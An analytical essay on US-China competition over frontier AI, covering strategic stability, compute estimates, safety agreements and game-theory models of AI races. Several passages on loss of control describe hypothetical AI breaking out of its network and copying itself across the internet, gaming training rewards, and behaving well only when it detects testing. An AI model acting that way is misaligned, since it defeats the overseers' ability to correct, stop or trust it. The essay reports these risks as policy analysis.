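# Competition between states over frontier AI: the risk of instability and the case for agreeing on safety

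## Who is competing, and what strategic instability means

The United States and China are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies do most of the building, but governments follow the contest closely because a large lead might bring military and economic power, and each side fears what the other would do with it. Strategic instability is the condition in which such fear gives states a strong reason to attack first or to rush. Rivals could try to reduce this instability through a shared understanding about AI safety, anything from common definitions to a binding treaty, while still competing over the rest.

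### The competitors and their chips

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. Chinese development is spread across far more companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are well known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others also maintain model families. Some newcomers come from other industries. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. An American official tracking Chinese frontier AI would have to watch dozens of firms, some of which had no models a year earlier.

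China has been catching up with the United States, as Chan and Castillo (2026) report in *As the world debates the risks of AI*. Both are far ahead of every other country, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated data collection from the research group Epoch AI.

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of calculations, and serving it to users takes more. These calculations run on specialised chips in data centres, whose capacity is known as "compute". According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

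One Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips inside AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The United States restricts which chips China can buy, and Janet Egan, who co-wrote a study of those restrictions, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's progress. The competition over AI therefore involves Taiwan, whose disputed status was a possible cause of war between the two powers long before they competed over AI.

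People usually argue that a lead in AI matters for security, as well as for profit, because it could compound. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on chips with built-in controls, describes how an early lead could help a state build better AI faster and advance in other technologies, so that laggards could not catch up for as long as the growth lasted. American politicians have taken up the idea. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach human-level AI first. President Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite both examples in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but doubt that China is yet racing towards the same goal.

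Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than any human; Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Some writers expect an "intelligence explosion", a fast passage from AGI to ASI, because AI that can do AI research could help design its successor, which could design the next one faster still. The state that controlled the resulting ASI might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, for instance by finding and destroying their nuclear missiles before launch. The political scientist James Fearon thinks decoys and other countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligent attacker, but a government would have to decide what to do about a rival's programme without knowing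 whether he is right.

### Stability in a crisis and stability over years

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state has a strong incentive to strike first or to rush to build up its arms. The term comes from nuclear strategy, and strategists have never agreed on its exact meaning, as Acton (2013) complains in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*. The usual definition combines *crisis stability*, the absence of an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, with *arms race stability*, the absence of an incentive to build up a nuclear force.

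Acton treats these as one problem on different timescales, because a state that thinks its forces are vulnerable may fire within minutes, put bombers on alert within hours, or spend years building more missiles. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the previous summer the United States had examined a plan for a first strike. The news seems to have contributed to the decision to put missiles in Cuba.

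A government would be responding to a crisis incentive if it decided to wreck a rival's data centre this week because it expected the rival's next model to be beyond its reach by next month. It would be responding to a racing incentive if it told its companies to skip a round of safety tests when no attack was in prospect. The two incentives need different remedies, since a telephone line between capitals might prevent the attack without making the tests any more likely to happen.

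Both arise from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in 1978, and Sarah Kreps applies it to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. When a state cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack, it assumes the worst and builds up its own, and the rival responds the same way. AI fits this pattern well because a system that can find weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in another country's.

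The nuclear comparison has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, although the competition may well include an arms race in military uses. Restraint is also much harder with frontier AI than with missiles, because a government that gives up frontier AI also gives up any benefits it would have brought to the country's hospitals and factories.

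States do not always want stability. During the Cold War, stability rested on mutual vulnerability. Each side could absorb an attack and still inflict unbearable damage in return, so neither gained by attacking first. But the essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that the United States also used nuclear threats to protect distant allies such as West Berlin, and those threats worked by raising the risk of war. Thomas Schelling, the economist most closely associated with the idea of stability, recommended both stability and such threats at about the same time. A country with a lead in AI might likewise prefer leverage to stability.

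### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control of the AI itself.

*Being overtaken* is the risk that governments talk about most. The state that starts a race may not be the one that wins it. Suppose the United States loosens its rules to speed up American companies, China responds with a crash programme that it would not otherwise have begun, and the Chinese programme finishes first. China has then won, if its system works as intended, and the United States is worse off than if it had never hurried.

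*War* could break out before any state finishes the race. A government might learn that a rival's AI has begun to improve itself quickly and may soon be able to track the government's missile submarines. It might then bomb the rival's data centres, and the rival might retaliate. If the conflict became nuclear, it would ruin both countries. But a state that finishes the race without a war has escaped this danger.

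*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In the 2025 collection, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives the example of an AI with the apparently harmless goal of advancing mathematics. It might break out of its computer network because it could pursue that goal with less interference outside. If such a system were superintelligent, the state that built it would gain nothing from winning the race, since the system would not obey. Losing the race would not protect the other state from a system that could copy itself across the internet. Loss of control would therefore harm both states, whereas a rival's victory in the race, or even a limited war, could still leave one of them better off.

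Developers cannot yet reliably make an AI pursue the goals they intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Much training rewards behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier systems can often tell when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it. None of this proves that a superintelligence would escape. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a threat that people cannot yet conceive of. It seems fair to reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, but this does not show how likely the threat is either. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

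The dangers also make one another worse. Rendall and colleagues hold that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. If so, each government that fears being overtaken has a reason to accept a greater risk of losing control of AGI.

### Why AI power is hard to count

Cold War governments could count missiles and bombers, but AI has no equivalent unit. The nearest is compute, and even that often has to be estimated from indirect evidence. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip. The analysts worked from satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and what they knew of the chips available.

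Smuggling makes the national total much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The gap between those figures equals the computing capacity of about sixteen Horingers. The H100-equivalent is also a rough unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, but peak speed alone doesn't determine how much useful work the chip will do.

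Even with a perfect count of a rival's chips, a government could not be sure how capable the rival's AI is. Brundage gives three reasons: a company from one country may control a data centre in another, outsiders can hardly tell what a given data centre is computing, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Testing finished models would not remove the uncertainty either, because Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often inaccurate, and a rival would not hand over an unreleased model for testing.

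War damages both sides, so two states that agree on each side's chance of winning should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer. They may fail if they disagree about those chances. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each. If both think the chances are even, each expects 40 from fighting (half of 100, minus the damage), so both prefer an equal split, which gives each 50. If each instead believes its own chance is 70%, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both 60. AI makes this mutual optimism more likely, because each government knows its own best systems but has to guess at the other's. A state may also enter a confrontation believing its weapons are ready when a cyberattack it hasn't noticed has disabled them.

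Experts disagree about how to respond to the uncertainty. Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous one, and that moving through it quickly and openly could make states safer. Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners and gives governments only weeks or months to understand changes that took years in the nuclear age. Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to watch one another's progress through published tests and visible data centres. But smuggled chips are hard to count and unreleased models are even harder to judge, which suggests that rivals would see less than the argument requires. Without that openness, a race would bring the dangers of speed and leave most of the uncertainty in place.

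### What rivals could agree on

Shared understandings range from weak to strong, and a good way to tell them apart is to ask what a state would lose if the other side cheated.

A state would lose almost nothing by agreeing to common definitions, and they are still worth having. Acton found that parties arguing over missile defence tended to misunderstand each other because they meant different things by "stability", and some Chinese scholars doubted that the classic concept could apply between two countries of unequal power. Similarly, two governments that both promise to prevent "loss of control" may mean different things by it.

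*Incident warnings* are a little more demanding. A government would have to admit to its rival that an AI system had escaped, or that a strange attack on the rival's networks was not deliberate, which would be embarrassing. Brundage points out that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis showed they needed one. Giving notice before releasing a major new model would serve a similar purpose. Diplomats call modest steps like these confidence-building measures, which lower the chance of misreading a rival without limiting what anyone may build.

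Rivals could also exchange test methods, so that developers in Shanghai and San Francisco would look for the same warning signs before releasing a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) is a modest step in this direction, setting out shared research priorities that include better evaluations of AI systems and ways to assess the risk of losing control of them. A state that shares a test may teach its rival something useful, but it does not have to share its models or slow its development.

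*Agreed prohibitions* go further because they rule something out. States might promise never to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, or not to build superintelligence until they know how to control it. At this point, states can gain by cheating. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and kept making them. If one government kept its promise on superintelligence and its rival did not, the rival could gain the decisive advantage that government feared. Brundage nonetheless thinks the norm against biological weapons slowed their spread to smaller states and terrorists, so a ban can be useful even without inspectors.

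*Verified limits on development* are the strongest kind. The parties would accept a ceiling, perhaps on the compute used for one model, and each could check that the other was keeping to it. Inspectors might visit data centres, or special hardware might confirm what a chip had been doing without revealing the model's secrets. The 2025 paper on hardware guarantees distinguishes two promises that such a system could support. States could assure one another that AI would not significantly change the balance of power between them. Or they could let the balance shift and guarantee only that nobody's AI would threaten another state's sovereignty, above all by undermining its nuclear deterrent. The narrower promise would leave far more room for competition, but inspectors would have to judge what an AI could do to a submarine fleet, which is much harder than counting chips.

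Chips are the natural thing to inspect for now, because few companies can make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty limited to the largest data centres would then not cover that work.

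## What game-theory models of a race predict

Whether a state would gain by breaking a promise to hold back depends on what it hopes to win, what it fears, and what it expects its rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show how these factors combine. A game theorist assigns each side a number, its *payoff*, for every outcome, and then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no side would gain by changing only its own.

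Writers on the AI race mostly argue about which of two games it resembles. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The only equilibrium is a race, and neither side can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless someone can punish a breach. In a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but races if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and a race are both equilibria, and the difficulty is convincing each government that the other will hold back.

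### A worked example

Suppose two evenly matched states could race to build superintelligence. If the winner keeps control of it, the winner gets +10 and the loser gets −10. If there is a catastrophe, each side gets −100. If both hold back, each gets 0.

If both sides race, each has an equal chance of winning, so the gains and losses from the contest average out to zero. Each side's expected payoff is then just the expected loss from a catastrophe, −100p, where p is the probability of catastrophe.

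If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which now has probability q. The racer expects 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q. The state that held back expects −10(1 − q) − 100q, or −10 − 90q. Three pairs of probabilities produce three different games:

| What a state expects if | p = 0.10, q = 0.05 | p = 0.15, q = 0.10 | p = 0.25, q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
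| it races alone | 4.5 | −1 | −1 |
| it alone holds back | −14.5 | −19 | −19 |
| both race | −10 | −15 | −25 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Both hold back |

At the lowest risks, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It expects 4.5 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −10 rather than −14.5 if the rival races. Both therefore race and expect −10, when they could have had 0. If the risk is 15% in a joint race (p) and 10% when one state races alone (q), a state no longer wants to race alone, because it would expect −1 rather than 0. It would still join a race that its rival had begun, because −15 is better than −19. If p rises to 25% while q stays at 10%, it would not join either, because it would expect −25 rather than −19. Both states then hold back without needing to trust each other.

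Racing alone is worthwhile only while q is below 1/11, or about 9%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, derives the general rule that this threshold equals the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the harm from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The harm from losing doesn't affect this threshold. It matters only once the rival is racing, when joining in is worthwhile as long as p is less than 0.10 + 0.9q. The title is too strong, because by the essay's own formula the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the risk is low enough.

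Other models have a similar threshold. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that two countries will speed up at the expense of safety when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, and that cooperation becomes stable when the risks are greater. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

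### The argument that racing defeats itself

People who want an American crash programme to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that rival governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that, if they are true, racing is a mistake.

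A state that expects a rival's AI programme to leave it at that rival's mercy has good reason to attack before the programme is finished. Loss of control also becomes more dangerous, because a system that could overpower any army could overpower its maker's. It becomes more likely too, because a decisive advantage requires a jump in capability too fast for other states to keep up, and that leaves less time to work out how to control the system than gradual progress would. If the programme succeeds, the few people in charge of it gain the same advantage over their own country that it has over other states. Democracy in the United States might therefore be lost even if the country won a race it had entered to protect democracy.

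Katzke and Futerman infer that the race is a trust dilemma. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it races to build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America holds back. The government considers these outcomes equally bad, so it races. Inspections that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision, which is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize verification.

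The argument is weakest on how large the danger must be. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and think any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or upheaval at home is enough to make both states prefer restraint. But in the worked example, a state that races alone still comes out ahead with a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is not negligible. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want above all to survive. A government that wanted to dominate the world for its own sake would value winning more and accept more risk to win.

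### How careful a racer will be

A state that races must still decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and many later models build on it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and one of them always succeeds. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

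A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum level of skill, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with haste. If μ is 10, a team gains one point by abandoning all its precautions, while skill can make a difference of ten. If μ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on how many precautions each team takes.

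The easiest case to solve is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. It also raises the chance of disaster by ε if it wins, at an expected cost of ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

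s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both increase it.

When each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. When everyone knows everything, what matters is the leader's margin over the team in second place, Δ. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, so it is careful when it is far ahead and reckless when someone is close behind. The formulas give these overall risks of disaster:

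| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams nearly halves the risk when they know their own capabilities. Going from two teams to five raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, the winner among many teams is probably highly skilled and therefore careful. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.0% for five teams and 4.7% for two. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between nations, and favouring lines of research in which rushing gives little advantage.

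At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, which may not be true of governments. In the worked example, the payoff from losing is 20 lower than from winning and the payoff from a catastrophe is 110 lower, so the enmity is only 0.18. At that level, the 33% and 42% in the first row of the table would fall to about 12% and 9%.

### When the state that is behind takes a gamble

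Everything happens at once in Armstrong and colleagues' model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that learn over time. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It also chooses each period whether to wait or to deploy either the most powerful version of the technology it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. The payoff is 0 for winning and −e for losing, while a disaster gives both states −1.

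A state at level 1 whose rival is at level 2 has only a crude system that it barely understands. Its choice depends mainly on its enmity towards the leader multiplied by the chance that deploying the crude system would settle the contest, for good or ill. If this product is very small, at most twice the risk of deploying a well-understood version, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster. If the product is somewhat larger, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the risk of disaster rises if it catches up, because both states then deploy. If the product is larger still, the laggard deploys its crude system at once, and the risk falls if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for certain ranges of the other quantities, and their calculations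 suggest that it holds more widely.

Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner. A runner who is level with the leader has a fair chance without cheating, and one who is hopelessly behind gives up, but one who is a little behind can win only by cheating. For the United States and China, this means that holding China back could make the race safer or more dangerous. Export controls that left Chinese developers far behind might end the temptation to gamble, but controls that left them slightly behind and convinced that defeat would be intolerable might create it. Greater enmity never makes the race safer in this model, so Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may be a better policy than trying to adjust the gap.

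*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models another way out of a race, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can be self-enforcing because each side gains by keeping to it. But when the prize for leading is high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

Safety research can also backfire. In one simulation by Stafford and colleagues, with enmity at 0.3, if deploying the most powerful version before mastering it carries a risk of more than about 20%, neither state does so. Once the risk is below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Similarly, in the worked example, cutting the risks from 15% and 10% to 10% and 5% turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, and two states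 that had been holding back start to race.

But if the two states were already racing, the same research helps both, since each now expects −10 instead of −15. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements help once states are deploying their most powerful systems anyway. The United States and China are already competing hard to build frontier AI, so sharing safety methods probably helps more often than it hurts. The exception would be a technology that both are avoiding because it is dangerous.

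### Four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. If the winner raced, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of escaping control, a figure taken from surveys of experts, but the chance is zero if the winner paused. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Uncontrolled superintelligence harms everyone by an amount C, which may be many times the value of winning.

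Racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective lead over a rival that pauses. How much this helps depends on technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is small even a slight lead nearly guarantees victory, and when σ is large luck plays a bigger part. Write B for 0.15/σ, and R for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Each state then has two thresholds:

- It pauses alongside a *pausing* rival if C is at least (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × R − 1.
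- It pauses in the face of a *racing* rival if C is at least (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × R − 1.

R is larger for the laggard than for the frontrunner, so the laggard needs to fear a catastrophe more before it will pause. The thresholds divide the possibilities into four worlds:

- In *preemption*, C is so low that a race is the only stable outcome.
- In *trust*, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
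- In *subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In *safe harmony*, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), two evenly matched states both race if C is below 1.6, are in the trust world if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause above that. The trust world disappears if one state has a lead that makes it 88% likely to win when both make the same choice. Both then race if C is below about 1.4, only the laggard races between there and about 3.6, and both pause above that. On this scale, C is 4.5 in the worked example, so two level states would need to trust each other to pause, but with a clear leader both would pause anyway.

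A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes restraint easier. For evenly matched states, reducing the prize W to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty σ lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less by sprinting when luck may decide the result.

Roussel and colleagues present this as a case for a moratorium, but in their formulas two pausing states keep competing, and one of them still wins superintelligence and its advantage, without any risk. That is closer to an agreement to compete safely than to a ban. Abraham and colleagues similarly assume that exactly one country always develops AGI and that the alternative to acceleration is a more careful pace. Both models therefore support safety agreements between states that keep competing more directly than they support a halt. They may also overstate the benefits of such agreements, because nobody yet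 knows how to build superintelligence without risk.

### The "suicide region"

If fear of catastrophe is what holds states back, a worse catastrophe should hold them back more. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't. AGI is worth V when a state deploys it, and deploying it costs I. With probability π it works safely and the follower gets a share S of the value. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each side D. The two sides expect:

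Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether it leads or follows, so it cancels out, and the state deploys once V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), regardless of the size of the disaster. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only once V reaches (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region" because a state there deploys even though it expects a net loss.

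Suppose deployment costs 1, the winner takes everything, AGI has an 80% chance of working safely, and a disaster causes a loss of 20. Each state will deploy once AGI is worth 1.25, although deployment has a negative expected value until AGI is worth 6.25. If a disaster causes a loss of 100, that second threshold rises to 26.25, but states still deploy at 1.25.

The result depends on the assumption that whenever one state waits, the other deploys at that moment with the same chance of failure. Waiting therefore never makes anyone safer. In the worked example, this assumption means that p equals q. A state facing a racing rival then compares −100p for joining the race with −10 − 90p for waiting, and joining is better unless catastrophe is certain. The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives,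 so the threshold for striking first rises with the damage a war would do. The choice over AGI would look like the nuclear one if a state knew that its rival was holding back.

Tan's assumption may suit the last weeks of a race without an agreement. Earlier on, a race between two states is probably riskier than a programme by one, because two hurried projects give two chances for an AI to escape. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states also take less care when the loser's tests, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

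If a state believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the cost of a disaster, D, again affects its decision, and the higher the state estimates that cost to be, the more reason it has to hurry. Going first gains it an extra value equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of success. If D is 20 and the chances are 80% and 70%, the extra value is 2, which is twice the whole cost of deployment. Tan notes that leaders of American AI companies have reasoned like this in public.

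Tan thinks voluntary pauses would fail and proposes changing the payoffs. Developers could put up money that they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without independent safety certification. Removing the problem entirely would require a sum twice the cost of the disaster. Tan admits nobody could pay that, though smaller sums would help. States could also agree to share the prize. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the follower 44% would raise the trigger from 1.25 to 11.25, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states taken together. Washington or Beijing seems unlikely to sign away 44% of the prize. Still, Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues also find that a race becomes safer as losing it becomes less bad.

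### Whether it is safer to know how the rival is doing

In Armstrong and colleagues' table of results, the risk is always lowest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team can judge whether cutting corners will help if it knows it has a close competitor, but not if it can't tell whether it is ahead or behind. They call this the curse of too much information, and it looks like an argument against the openness that most proposals for cooperation include.

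The finding depends partly on their rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the rule with a lottery weighted by performance. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

exp(m × k) / (exp(m × k) + exp(m × k of the rival))

where m measures how *decisive* the race is. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and when m is very large the smallest lead guarantees victory. In their main example, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. At that point a state that is level with its rival and gives up a tenth of its safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. In less decisive races, openness makes things safer, because states often discover that they are far apart and compete less. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but governments can hardly choose not to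 know how good their own AI is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the decisiveness of the AI race to be low early on, when nobody knows which research will pay off, and high near the end, when developers can see what remains to be done. If an intelligence explosion were possible and two developers were both close to it, a lead of a few weeks might decide the race, and news that the rival was just as close could set off a sprint. Tan, reasoning differently, similarly concludes that reliable monitoring calms a race while the rival is clearly far from success but may cause a rush to deploy when it is near. Governments that want to be open with each other would therefore do better to start early.

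Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with history. In 1957 Khrushchev falsely boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American planners could not check the claim and believed they were behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union four, and by 1965 the American total was over 1,000. Better information might have prevented this build-up. Information had the opposite effect when the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed the Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and they sped up a programme they had neglected. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the model. The missile race also fits poorly, because the model is about neglected precautions rather than the number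 of missiles built.

These results all concern information about capability, whereas an agreement on safety needs information about conduct, such as whether a rival ran the tests it promised to run. In a trust dilemma, information about conduct makes restraint possible, because each side will hold back if it can see the other doing so. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements out of their model, but they accept that information may help states where agreements are possible, by letting each respond to what the other does. The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, since an inspector who checks an AI's safety tests will learn something about how capable the AI is. But the game-theory models give no reason to hide safety practices, and some reason to be careful about announcing that a breakthrough is near.

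### Payoffs that nobody has measured

Every number in these models is an assumption. Nobody has measured the value of winning a race to superintelligence or the probability of a catastrophe, and small changes in the assumed values can reverse a model's conclusion. The worked example becomes a different game when q passes 9%, and no current method can tell a risk of 5% from one of 12%. The models can show which beliefs would make restraint sensible for a state, but not which beliefs are true or which ones governments hold.

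In most of the models, both sides also agree about the risk. But one government might believe the figures that produce a prisoner's dilemma (p = 0.10, q = 0.05) while the other believes those that produce a trust dilemma (p = 0.15, q = 0.10). The more optimistic government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one would have kept a promise to hold back, but it races too because it can see that its rival will. A difference of five percentage points in each estimate is therefore enough to make both race. Inspections alone would not help here, because they would only confirm that the optimistic government was racing. The two governments would first need to bring their estimates of the danger closer together, which is a reason to share safety research before trying to agree on limits.

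States are not single players. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders face an election every four years, which rewards choices that may be bad for the country in the long run. The companies that build frontier AI and the people who run them also have their own payoffs. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might value winning far more than a state would.

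Finally, many of these games give each state only one decision, but real governments make many. A state that sees its rival speed up in March can respond in April, and the prospect of that response can keep rivals cooperating even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both expect the game to go on. A decisive strategic advantage would end the game, so if governments believe one is within reach, the threat of a later response deters them less and the single-decision models become a better guide. Cooperation has better prospects than those models suggest if governments expect AI to spread gradually.

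## Whether fear of falling behind could lead to an attack

A government that thinks its rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage can attack the rival's programme as well as speed up its own. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a preemptive attack forestalls a blow that the attacker thinks is imminent. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organisation, discusses both in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The attacker could use methods ranging from cyberattacks and sabotage to missile strikes, and the targets could include data centres, chip factories, power supplies and researchers.

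### Why a weakening state might fight now

Some wars start because each side overrates its own chances. A preventive war can start even when both states know exactly how strong they each are, because the one gaining strength cannot credibly promise not to use it later.

Fearon set out the standard condition in 1995, in an article on why states fail to find bargains that would spare them a war. Two states share a benefit that recurs every year. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it from then on. The rising state would win a war today with probability p₁, and a war next year or later with probability p₂. A benefit that arrives next year is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now. A war costs the declining state c, measured in years of the whole benefit. The declining state attacks now if

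δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

Suppose the benefit is worth 100 a year and δ is 0.9, so owning it forever is worth 1,000. A war would cost each side 100, so c is 1. The two states are evenly matched today, but advanced AI will raise the rising state's chance of winning to 80% next year. The left side of the formula is then 0.22 and the right side is 0.01, so the declining state attacks.

If the declining state fights today, it expects 400, which is half of 1,000 minus the cost of the war. If it waits, fighting next year will be worth only 100, so its rival will have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if the rival gave up all of the first year's benefit to keep the peace, waiting would be worth only 190.

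Both states would prefer to split the benefit equally for ever, which is worth 500 to each. But in a year the rising state would expect 700 from a war and would have no reason to settle for 500. The other state therefore cannot rely on a promise to keep splitting the benefit equally, even if the rising state's leaders mean it sincerely today.

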